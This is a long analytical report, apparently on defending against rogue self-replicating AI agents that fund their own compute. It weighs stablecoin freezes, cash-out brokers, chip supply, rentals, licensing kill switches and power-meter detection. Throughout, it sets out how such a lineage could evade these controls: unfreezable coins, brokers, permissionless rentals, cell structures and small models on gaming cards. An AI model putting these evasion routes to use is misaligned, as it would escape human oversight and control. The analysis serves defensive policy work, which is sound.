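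According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the freeze doesn't require a court order, but confiscating the money typically does. To return the money, Tether destroys the frozen tokens and issues the same number of new ones to the authorities or the victims. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports that Tether has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and returned about 1.2 billion this way. Defenders who only want to stop a lineage from paying its bills don't have to wait for confiscation.

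Tether needs several approvals to freeze an address, which delays freezes by up to 44 minutes on Tron, the blockchain where it freezes the most addresses. BlockSec examined 8,310 freezes on Ethereum and Tron between November 2017 and February 2026 and found that the targets had moved about $215.5 million before the freeze took effect. That is roughly 4% of the $5.17 billion that DailyCoin's *Inside Tether's Freeze Machine* gives as the total Tether had frozen. According to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, Tether defends the delay as a protection against abuse in a system that holds more than $100 billion. That seems fair, since if one key were enough to freeze an address, a thief who stole it could freeze anyone's money.

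Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds quickly when a theft is obvious. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking unit. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million of its stablecoin, USDC, three minutes later. In total, issuers and one blockchain's security council froze about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the stolen money.

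This is close to the best case for a freeze, because the victim noticed at once, the sums were enormous and several companies were already watching the wallets. An agent that receives $200 a week for writing code triggers no alarm, so the time it takes to find its wallet matters far more than the 37 minutes.

### How Tether and Circle differ

AMLBot reports that Tether froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, while Circle froze $109 million at 372. Part of the gap arises because Tether's coin, USDT, is larger than Circle's USDC and has a strong position on Tron. The comparison is fairer on Ethereum, where USDT's supply was about twice USDC's in February 2026. Wu and colleagues find that Tether had still frozen 13 times as much money there.

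Most of the remaining gap comes from policy. Tether often acts on requests from police and tracing companies, whereas Circle waits for an order. Hackers who robbed the crypto platform Drift in 2026 converted their loot into USDC and moved it to another blockchain, and customers blamed Circle for not stopping them. Fortune (2026) reports that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that freezing money at a private company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary". Circle's speed after the Binance theft is hard to reconcile with waiting for a court, although an urgent request from law enforcement could explain it.

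The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 narrows the difference by requiring issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. It takes effect by January 2027. The act doesn't require issuers to act on suspicion alone, so defenders who have good evidence about a lineage but no order would be more likely to get a freeze from Tether.

Tether has also been slow to freeze some wallets. In June 2023, Israel publicly announced that it was seizing the money of a man linked to 39 addresses. Tether left 34 of those addresses unfrozen until March 2024, and more than $34.6 million left his wallets after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows* (2026). The same Senate staff complain that Tether ignored strong signs of illicit finance when it had no formal notice, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *US senator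 seeks probes into Tether over Iran wallets* (2026). Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, counters that the company froze Iranian addresses an average of four weeks before the US Treasury named them.

Both accounts can be true, because Tether decides case by case. Wu and colleagues could match only 41 of the 2,113 frozen addresses in their main dataset to an entry on the Treasury's sanctions list, and they traced another 139 to court records. Much of a stablecoin issuer's enforcement therefore has no public explanation. This discretion helps defenders who need a fast decision about a lineage, but it leaves them dependent on a company's goodwill.

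### How much money leaves before a freeze

Wu and colleagues have the best measurements of what freezes miss. They found that 7.3% of frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of frozen USDC addresses were already empty when the freezes took effect. Counting addresses that held less than $1,000 raises the figures to about 20% and 24%.

| Time before the freeze | Bursts of withdrawals | Amount withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
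| Up to 4 minutes | 9 | $26 million |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | 494 | $151 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,232 | $1,552 million |

In the 88 days before these addresses were frozen, $1.73 billion left them, compared with the $1.41 billion that Tether caught. Not all of this was evasion, because some of the withdrawals must have been ordinary spending, and money that passed through several of the addresses may be counted more than once. Only about 10% of the money left in the last 26.5 hours, so earlier detection would have saved much more of it than an instant freeze.

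A freeze also locks up only what an address holds at the time. An agent that spends its income as soon as it arrives loses very little and can receive its next payment at a new address. The loss is greatest for a lineage that keeps its money in one shared wallet or is saving for something expensive, such as a new copy.

Suppose each copy saves its surplus of $32 a week in a stablecoin and needs $320 to start another copy. Without freezes this takes T = 10 weeks. Now suppose that freezes strike at random, λ times a week on average, and that each one takes all of a copy's savings. The chance of saving for T weeks without a freeze is exp(−λT), so a copy suffers exp(λT) − 1 freezes on average before it succeeds. Since freezes come 1/λ weeks apart on average, the expected wait is

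W = (exp(λT) − 1)/λ

If a copy's wallet is frozen once every ten weeks on average, its expected wait before spawning rises from 10 weeks to 17. A freeze every five weeks raises the wait to 32 weeks, and one every two and a half weeks raises it to 134. Frequent freezes can therefore greatly slow a lineage's spawn rate without disabling any running copies. The main difficulty is finding each copy's wallet that often.

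Qu and colleagues likewise suggest attaching legal obligations to an agent's assets, so that a court can freeze or seize those assets even when nobody takes responsibility for the agent. They would also keep the people who deploy the agent or profit from it liable.

### Coins without an issuer

No company can freeze bitcoin or ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a self-held wallet. After the Binance theft, the attacker still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes TRM Labs as calling these assets "beyond any issuer's reach". However, whether a coin can be frozen also depends on the network that holds it. The security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether there.

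A lineage that saves in these coins takes on price risk. If the agent in the example keeps four weeks' rent, $672, in ether and the price falls by 20%, it loses $134, about four weeks of its surplus. Holding a smaller reserve reduces this risk, but then a short gap in income could leave the agent unable to pay its host. Suppliers who prefer stable prices may also demand a stablecoin or charge extra.

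None of this is a serious obstacle for a well-funded lineage. A backer who provided ten years of rent could accept a large fall in the coins' price. Defenders could still watch payments on the public ledger and pressure exchanges that buy the coins from the lineage's suppliers, but they could no longer seize the money directly.

Iran's use of stablecoins suggests that people move away from a coin when its issuer becomes stricter. USDT's share of the money moving through wallets that TRM Labs attributes to Iran fell from 67% in 2025 to 14% by August 2026, according to CoinGape's *Tether CEO Claims Wallet Freezes Cut Iran-Linked Stablecoin Volumes by 94%* (2026). Tether froze about $550 million of Iran-linked USDT in 2026, which probably contributed. These shares cover only identified wallets, and a lower share for USDT doesn't mean that less money moved, because much of it may have switched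 to other coins.

### Cash-out brokers and the limits of regulating exchanges

Someone who can't use an exchange can sell coins to a cash-out broker, who provides ordinary money for a fee and doesn't ask where the coins came from. Many brokers advertise on the messaging service Telegram. They often work through "guarantee" platforms, marketplaces that hold a customer's money until the broker has delivered.

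The tracing company Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). These networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years, while exchanges' share of the laundering fell. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026) puts the total laundered in 2020 at $10 billion.

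Stricter exchanges probably pushed some criminals towards brokers, but the numbers aren't enough to prove it, because cryptocurrency also became much more popular over those years and Chainalysis got better at recognising launderers. Estimates also vary widely. A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites the $16 billion next to a TRM Labs estimate of over $100 billion for the Chinese networks.

Even the lowest figure is far more than a lineage would need. A thousand copies, each spending $168 a week, would spend $8.7 million a year, about 0.05% of what the Chinese-language networks handled. Closing some of the brokers wouldn't create a shortage. Whale Alert's *Crypto money laundering balloons to $82B as Chinese-language services dominate, Chainalysis says* (2026) notes that when authorities disrupt a hub, its vendors usually move to other channels.

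The fee is a more promising constraint. Let C be a copy's weekly costs, q the share that it has to pay in ordinary money and f the broker's fee as a share of the coins it receives. The copy then needs a weekly income of

C(1 − q) + Cq/(1 − f)

If a copy's costs are C = $168 and the assumed cash-out fee is 10%, a copy that needs ordinary money for a quarter of its costs has to earn $173 to break even, which leaves $27 of its $200. A copy that needs ordinary money for all of its costs has to earn $187, which leaves $13, and a 16% fee would leave it with nothing. Pressure on brokers therefore matters most for copies that run on their own machines, and hardly at all for those that rent from a host who accepts coins.

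Brokers are also risky for the lineage. A broker can keep the coins and deliver nothing at little risk, because the lineage can't go to the police, and any broker may be an informant. Dealing with criminals would also make a lineage with an honest income harder to mistake for a small business, since tracing companies flag wallets that have had such dealings. Defenders therefore have a reason to monitor the brokers they can identify rather than shut each one down immediately.

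### Who else loses access to money

Freezes sometimes affect innocent people. Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets frozen after the theft did not belong to the hackers, and warns that stablecoins could be at risk in any wallet that stolen money has passed through. A trader who unknowingly buys stolen coins can lose access to them, and perhaps to everything else at the same address.

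It is hard to say how often this happens. DailyCoin counts 744 addresses that Tether has unfrozen out of 9,856, or 7.5%. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, by the law firm EMM Legal, puts the share at 3.6%. These low numbers could mean that Tether makes few mistakes, or that victims rarely get them corrected. The second explanation is plausible because most owners of frozen wallets never see the evidence, and a lawyer may cost more than the wallet contains.

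Freezing a shared address does even more harm. Many people trade through pools, which are programs that hold all their users' coins at one address. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that blacklisting a pool would affect every user, innocent or not. In the earlier example, freezing the host's wallet would cut off 999 other customers' payments to stop one agent.

Account closures can do harm on a larger scale because banks and exchanges have a reason to be overcautious. Suppose an exchange earns $500 a year from a customer and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that serving them will lead to a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $1,000, so the exchange is better off closing the account, even though 999 out of 1,000 such customers would never have led to a fine. Investigating each customer might cost more than the $500 the exchange earns from them.

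The US Department of Justice ran into this problem with Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013. The department tried to stop fraudulent merchants by investigating the banks and payment processors that handled their money, and it issued more than 50 subpoenas. A bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had already published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included lawful businesses such as gun shops alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders, gun dealers and others complained that they had broken no law but banks were closing their accounts.

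The programme's supporters replied that it targeted real fraud, and some of the lenders involved were lending illegally. People still dispute how many lawful firms lost accounts because of it, since banks rarely explain why they close one. The regulator withdrew its list in 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the programme was over. Anger about it lasted much longer, and in August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against denying people banking services because of their beliefs or lawful business activities.

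Selling computing power for cryptocurrency is lawful, and so is running an agent that pays its own costs. If governments threatened to fine exchanges for any contact with a rogue lineage, exchanges would probably stop serving all such businesses, including hosts that were willing to cooperate. Some of those hosts would then turn to cash-out brokers, whose records defenders can't subpoena.

Under a narrower approach, exchanges would act only on evidence about a particular wallet or host, and would give the owner a quick way to appeal. A host that had an agent from a lineage as a customer could keep its exchange account if it closed the agent's account and helped investigators find the rest of the lineage. This approach requires much more work per case than a blanket ban, and a host outside the reach of cooperative exchanges could ignore it. But it would spare the host's other 999 customers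 in the case of the agent that pays $168 a week.

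## Hardware: chips already in circulation, replacements and rented machines

Money keeps a lineage going only if it buys computing power, which comes from chips that somebody has to make. Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once. A lineage can buy its own GPUs or rent other people's. Defenders can impose conditions on chips that haven't left the factory, but they have little control over the millions already in use.

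### From the factory to the second-hand market

Nvidia and a few competitors design AI chips, and other companies make them in factories called fabs. To print the circuits of the most advanced chips onto silicon, fabs need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Other firms supply the memory that sits beside the processor. Companies such as Super Micro build the chips into servers, often eight to a server, and sell them to cloud providers, universities and dealers. Many of these servers are resold years later.

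The early stages of the chip supply chain are very concentrated. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

| Stage | Suppliers | What defenders could control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and a few competitors | Security features in new chips |
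| Chip-making machines | ASML alone for the most advanced type | Construction of new fabs |
| Fabrication | Mostly TSMC | The number of new chips |
| Memory | Three main companies | The number of new chips |
| Servers | Several large manufacturers and many small ones | Records of the first buyer |
| Rental | A few huge cloud companies and many smaller hosts | Identity checks on customers |
| Resale | Dealers and private sellers everywhere | Very little |

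No lineage could build an advanced chip factory in secret. Barnett and colleagues consider a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which rival countries could easily verify. They also think governments could start tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors without new technology.

Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's computing power for AI would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made during those two years would provide about nine-tenths of the total by the end. A rule for new chips would therefore soon cover most of the world's capacity. But the remaining tenth would still consist of millions of chips, and a lineage needs only a tiny part of it.

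Shortages help defenders a little, because a lineage that wants new hardware has to bid against some of the richest companies in the world. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Our latest work*, reports that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. Memory is also getting more expensive, according to CSET's *Supply chains*.

### What a capable model needs

A GPU can run a model quickly only if the model's weights fit in its memory. Operators often compress a model to 4 bits per parameter, or half a byte, which costs some accuracy. If the text being processed takes up another 20% (an assumption), a model with P billion parameters needs

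M = 1.2 × 0.5 × P = 0.6P gigabytes

| Machine | Memory | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB | 40 billion parameters |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 53 billion |
| Server with eight H100 chips | 640 GB | 1.1 trillion |
| Server with eight B300 chips | 2,304 GB | 3.8 trillion |

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are probably no smaller. A model of that size barely fits on a server with eight H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A model ten times larger would need ten of those servers, or three servers with B300s. Desktop computers with hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory can also hold a trillion-parameter model, but they generate text much more slowly.

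Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a single consumer GPU lagged the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that gap hasn't changed, such a GPU in late 2026 can run a model comparable to the best of late 2025. However, most of these measures are benchmark scores, and a small model that answers exam questions well may still fail at a long task.

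At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the GPUs in an eight-chip server cost $240,000. The agent from the earlier example, which has $32 a week left after paying its bills, would need 144 years to save that much, though it could save up for a $2,000 gaming card in 14 months. Because a server can handle requests from many agents at once, 40 agents could pool their surplus and buy the GPUs for a shared server in under four years. That server would be a better target, since switching it off would stop all 40.

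### Why a purchase threshold loses force

A government could require dealers to report anyone who buys eight or more AI chips. This would catch someone setting up a server for a trillion-parameter model without affecting gamers. But agents need less and less hardware for a given level of ability.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026), Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

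If a task needs eight chips today and the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, one chip will be enough after ln 8/ln g years. If g is 13, that takes about ten months.

Hardware needs probably fall more slowly than prices. Competition reduces sellers' profit margins as well as their costs, and a model can become cheaper to run without needing less memory. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that prices fall more slowly, by five to ten times a year. Roodman and Bye find that the price decline for any particular score slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If hardware needs fell fivefold a year, one chip would be enough in under 16 months. Even if they only halved each year, it would take three years.

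Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold for reporting chip sales, but once it reaches one chip, dealers would have to report every gamer who buys a graphics card. Lawmakers could instead test the best open-weight models each year and set the threshold at the hardware those models need. The tests would at least show when the threshold had stopped being useful.

Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily make a lineage richer, because its clients can buy the same cheap models and will pay less for the same work. An agent gains little if its costs and its fees both fall 13-fold. This isn't a problem for a lineage that has a backer or one whose only goal is survival.

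### How long the existing chips would last

If a share f of chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N0(1 − f)^t

and half are left after ln 2/(−ln(1 − f)) years. With f = 9%, this comes to about 7.3 years.

The 9% agrees closely with the best-known measurements. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, the annual failure rate would have been 9.1%. Some of those chips probably went back to work after a reset or repair, so the true rate of permanent failure is likely lower. At half the 9.1% rate, the stock would take about 15 years to halve. Meta's chips were also new and under heavy load, and older chips in a dusty office could fail more or less often.

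Chip failures could disrupt a lineage sooner than these half-lives suggest. A trillion-parameter model takes up nearly all the memory of an eight-H100 server, so one failed chip can stop it. At a 9% annual failure rate, the chance that all eight chips survive the first year is 0.91^8, or 47%. A lineage with several servers could move working chips between them, but this requires a person on site and, for some designs, a specialist.

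A small number of replacements is also enough to stop the decline. A lineage with 100 chips loses about nine a year at this failure rate, so nine new ones a year keep it at 100 indefinitely. A lineage's chip count eventually settles at about the number it obtains each year divided by the annual failure rate. To hold a lineage to ten chips, defenders would have to keep it from getting even one replacement a year.

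Obsolescence is a more serious problem for the lineage than breakage. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's list, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A lineage that lost 9% of its chips over that year and got no new ones would end it with about a fifth of its former share of world capacity. Its old chips would also use more electricity than newer ones for the same work, but they wouldn't become worse at what they already did. Obsolescence also makes hardware easier to buy, because companies sell their old servers when newer ones are cheaper to run.

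### Locating chips and switching them off

Governments could register AI chips and require owners to report each sale, as many countries do for cars. This would extend the records manufacturers already keep of their chips' first buyers. But a register would identify only a chip's legal owner, who may rent it to a customer they know nothing about.

A location check can confirm roughly where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, which uses a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can't be further away than

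d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delays. The method can distinguish countries, but it can't pick out a building.

Nvidia already has a similar product, Fleet Intelligence, which collects data from a program that customers install on their servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a small part of the world's stock. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter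 of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia hasn't given a date for the new requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips sent abroad. It had not become law as of December 5, 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. An industry group had called tracking "potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

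The bill is fairly loose. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), a company could comply through inspections or sworn statements instead of timed signals. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so an owner might be able to move chips before the inspectors arrive. That version also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

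Location checks would do little against a lineage even if every chip had to pass them. They exist to stop chips from reaching China, so a server in Malaysia that rents time to a rogue agent would pass.

Chips that need a licence to run would give defenders much more power. The owner would regularly download a signed licence for each chip, and the chip would check the signature and stop working once the licence expired. With 30-day licences, an authority that refused to renew one would disable the chip after 15 days on average, without having to physically locate it. The authority would still need to know which chips the lineage was using, or else make every owner prove their identity at each renewal.

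Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the Center for a New American Security proposed such a licence in 2024. The center noted that existing versions of the technology would have to become much harder to tamper with. Barnett and colleagues also give on-chip controls their lowest readiness rating. Foster plans to introduce a licensing bill in 2027. By contrast, the text of the Chip Security Act quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* rules out any reading that would require a kill switch.

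The main objection to licences is that somebody could steal the power to switch chips off. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* reports that Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in 2025 that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". A licensing system needn't be secret, but it would still depend on a signing key that hackers would badly want. Rogue agents might also want the key, to disable the chips that defenders rely on. Foreign governments would also dislike giving Washington the power to switch off chips in their data centres.

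Licences could affect only chips that contain the necessary hardware. Even if factories started adding it tomorrow, chips already in servers and gaming computers would be unaffected.

### Smuggled chips

US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, offer the best evidence on how well a chip embargo holds. The United States has a strong motive to enforce them, and American companies design nearly all the best chips, but large numbers have still reached China. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, enough for 17,500 eight-GPU servers. Those chips would have made up about 6% of China's capacity for running AI models, or up to 30% on the highest estimates.

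Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters. The company told reporters in October 2026 that the diversion in recent court cases was under half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That figure includes only smuggling that prosecutors found. The security firm Lava searched for GPU monitoring pages left open to the internet and found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at IP addresses in China, including 32 B300s. Lava doesn't treat its count as proof of smuggling, because owners elsewhere could have routed their traffic through China and some of these models may have been legal there.

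Smugglers often work through front companies and third countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In the same article, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that US export officials cannot reliably track where chips go after they leave the country. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through universities and transit countries in Southeast Asia.

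Export controls would work even less well against a lineage than this evidence suggests. They restrict where chips go, but in most countries almost anyone can still buy one legally, so a lineage's human helper in Germany or Brazil wouldn't need a smuggler. To keep chips from a lineage, governments would have to check every buyer everywhere, and they have struggled to check even the buyers of truckloads. A lineage also needs far fewer chips than China does, so a leak too small to matter for export policy could supply it for decades.

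Smuggling has drawbacks that would be hard for a lineage to bear. Illicit dealers charge heavily for the risk, and they can cheat a customer who can't complain. Nvidia refuses to service or support diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, so broken machines are harder to repair. The people involved can also become informants. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports. A similar reward could work against lineages, although someone would have to fund it when there was no rich company to fine.

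### Who owns the machines for rent

A lineage that rents machines can avoid most of these difficulties. It needs no delivery address, it can start within minutes, and it leaves repairs to the owner. Permissionless compute markets, which don't check who their customers are, are an obvious place to look.

A rental market usually owns few or no machines. Its software matches customers with hosts and handles the payments. The hosts include small data centres with spare capacity, cryptocurrency miners who have switched to AI, companies that bought more chips than they needed, and people who rent out their gaming computers overnight. These owners have names, buildings and power bills, even if the market's software runs on a blockchain that nobody controls.

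GPU hosts also have a strong financial reason to accept any customer who pays. A host who spends $240,000 on eight GPUs and wants to recover the money over four years has to charge about $0.86 an hour for each, before electricity, if the chips are always busy. If they are idle 60% of the time, the price rises to $2.14. Idle chips may be common. Lava found that nearly 60% of the 12,000 or so GPUs it observed worldwide were idle, though its sample isn't representative of the industry.

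The same investment gives the host something to lose, because a court can seize a $240,000 server. A host who willingly ignored customers' identities may become much more careful after one seizure makes the news. Hosts with a single gaming card have less at stake, and there are far more of them. As small models improve, these hosts become more useful to a lineage, and defenders have to deal with many more people to get the same effect.

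Permissionless markets are still minor suppliers of computing power. Allen and colleagues find little real adoption of decentralised infrastructure in mainstream AI, and think the industry hasn't yet shown where it can compete with centralised platforms on cost. Closing these markets would therefore hurt few ordinary AI users, but it might not hurt a lineage much either, because many conventional hosts require only an email address and a payment.

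Governments have begun to regulate rentals, for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. New US rules on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Eastland describes them as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters that could train advanced models. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one, so a lineage could stay well below the scale that worries export officials. The rules may still help, because hosts have to identify their customers to find out whether they are Chinese.

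### Could anyone lock down eight-GPU servers?

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) started an online forum debate in which this question came up. Segerie argues that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an agent can reliably earn that much, the agents can multiply exponentially. He thinks nobody will be able to eradicate such a model once it is loose and able to adapt, because it needs to survive in only one place to spread again.

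A sceptic in the discussion accepted that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. The sceptic also thought the agents would become more conspicuous as they multiplied. Others replied that defenders would have to control every sale and rental of servers with eight H100s, which seemed very difficult. One participant had rented three of them the week before without any identity check.

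The most detailed reply pointed to the huge number of untracked GPUs worldwide, in data centres and gaming computers. Even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated gaming cards, some other countries would probably keep laxer rules, perhaps to attract AI developers. The machines could sit in ordinary office buildings, and the agents could organise themselves in separate cells so that discovering one wouldn't expose the rest.

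The same participant conceded that rogue agents probably couldn't get anywhere near 5% of the world's GPUs, and that their position would worsen over time as governments and manufacturers handled new chips more carefully. Another participant estimated that a frontier model might need eight to twelve servers, which would make each installation more expensive and easier to notice.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. It looks feasible to keep a lineage small, because anyone who buys thousands of new chips has to deal with a few suppliers, but close to impossible to keep it from having any hardware at all, because so many chips are already in circulation.

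It is less clear that supply controls get tighter with time. They do if the relevant measure is a lineage's share of the world's computing power, which shrinks quickly when the lineage can't get new chips. But the number of agents it can run may still grow. If a stock of unregistered chips gets no additions and loses 9% of its chips each year, while the hardware needed for each agent halves each year, the number of agents the stock can support grows by 82% a year.

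Whether this is alarming depends on what the agents do. Agents that sell their work have to compete with newer models, and agents that hide from defenders have to outwit them, so both become less effective as they fall behind. But some abilities stay dangerous even when other people have better models. For those, a shrinking share of world capacity offers little protection, and it would matter more to keep the weights of such models from getting out.

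### Who else needs these chips

Almost everyone who buys a GPU has a legitimate reason. If 30 million people a year bought gaming cards and 1,000 of them were buying for a rogue AI lineage (both numbers are assumptions), a purchase register would contain 30,000 entries for every useful one. At five minutes per entry, registration would take buyers 2.5 million hours a year. The register would also show who owns expensive equipment and where they live, which could help burglars choose targets.

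Politicians have shown little interest in going that far. Brian Mast, the congressman behind a bill to require export licences for AI chips, said he'd have no business interfering with their sale if they were only for Xbox games, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Barnett and colleagues hope that consumer computers could be exempt from monitoring even under a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. They make an exception if advanced models have already spread or need very little hardware, the same conditions that would let a lineage run on gaming cards.

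Rules on servers would probably burden small firms and university researchers most. An inspection that costs $5,000 adds 2% to the price of a $240,000 server, but it would more than triple the price of a $2,000 workstation. Large companies can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of servers. Researchers also buy second-hand machines because they can't afford new ones, and a strict resale register would make second-hand machines scarcer.

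Location software reduces customers' privacy because it reports to the manufacturer what equipment they have and where it is. Lava's survey was possible only because organisations had left similar monitoring data publicly accessible. A company that gathers such data from every data centre in the world becomes an attractive target for spies.

Rules for sellers and hosts of eight-GPU servers would be much less intrusive than rules for every card, because they would not affect tens of millions of gamers. A host could verify each customer who rents a whole server for more than a few days, and a dealer could record who buys one. For now, these checks would cover the machines that can run the strongest open-weight models at full speed. They would miss a lineage that runs small models on gaming cards, and small models keep getting better.

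## Electricity: what consumption reveals and who can disconnect it

Defenders can also look for a lineage's own machines by their electricity use. An eight-GPU server in a house would stand out, but this method, much like rules for hardware dealers, would miss a gaming computer.

### Power at three scales

A machine that draws P kilowatts around the clock uses 24P kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. An average American home uses about 30 kWh.

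| Equipment | Power draw | Use per day | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with one gaming card | 0.5 kW | 12 kWh | 40% of a home |
| Server with eight H100 chips | 10.4 kW | 250 kWh | Eight homes |
| 1,000 such servers | 10.4 MW | 250,000 kWh | Over 8,000 homes |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or roughly 10 kW for a server with eight. Newer machines do more work per watt but also draw more power. A server with eight B300s needs about 14 kW, and a desktop with an RTX 5090 can use 18 kWh a day if it runs constantly.

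Electricity is a small expense for a lineage. At 17 cents per kWh, roughly what American households pay, electricity for the H100 server costs $297 a week. If 40 agents share the server, as in the earlier example, each pays about $7 out of an income of $200. Higher electricity prices would hardly slow such a lineage, and it has little reason to steal power.

### What the power company can see

Older meters give one total a month, but smart meters record use every hour or every 15 minutes, which also shows when the power was used. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit noted in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) that a refrigerator, a television and a grow light all draw power differently. A busy server draws a lot of power steadily, day and night. A home charger for an electric car can draw as much, but only for a few hours at a time, so a week of hourly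 readings could distinguish the two.

A desktop is much harder to notice. It uses about 365 kWh a month, roughly the same as an electric car driven 1,200 miles.

Power companies can also look for electricity that no customer has paid for. They put a meter on the local transformer, which feeds a group of buildings, and compare its reading with the customers' meters:

U = E_T − ΣE_i − L

The unexplained energy is U = E_T − ΣE_i − L, where E_T is the energy that leaves the transformer, ΣE_i is the total on the customers' meters, and L is the normal loss in the wires. Suppose a transformer supplies 1,800 kWh in a day to 50 homes whose meters add up to 1,500 kWh, and the wires lose 50 kWh. The missing 250 kWh could be going to a server on an illegal connection. If a household pays for the server's electricity, its meter counts the 250 kWh and U is zero. The calculation can therefore reveal theft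 of any size, but not a server whose electricity is paid for.

A large site, such as one that needs 10 MW, has to apply to the power company for a grid connection before it switches anything on, and the process usually involves months of planning and a named customer. A single server needs no application, because a typical American house has a supply of 200 amps at 240 volts, or 48 kW. Workshops and small factories often have enough capacity for dozens of servers.

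### What heat adds

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. An eight-GPU server gives off about as much heat as seven electric heaters on full, and the owner has to get that heat out of the building.

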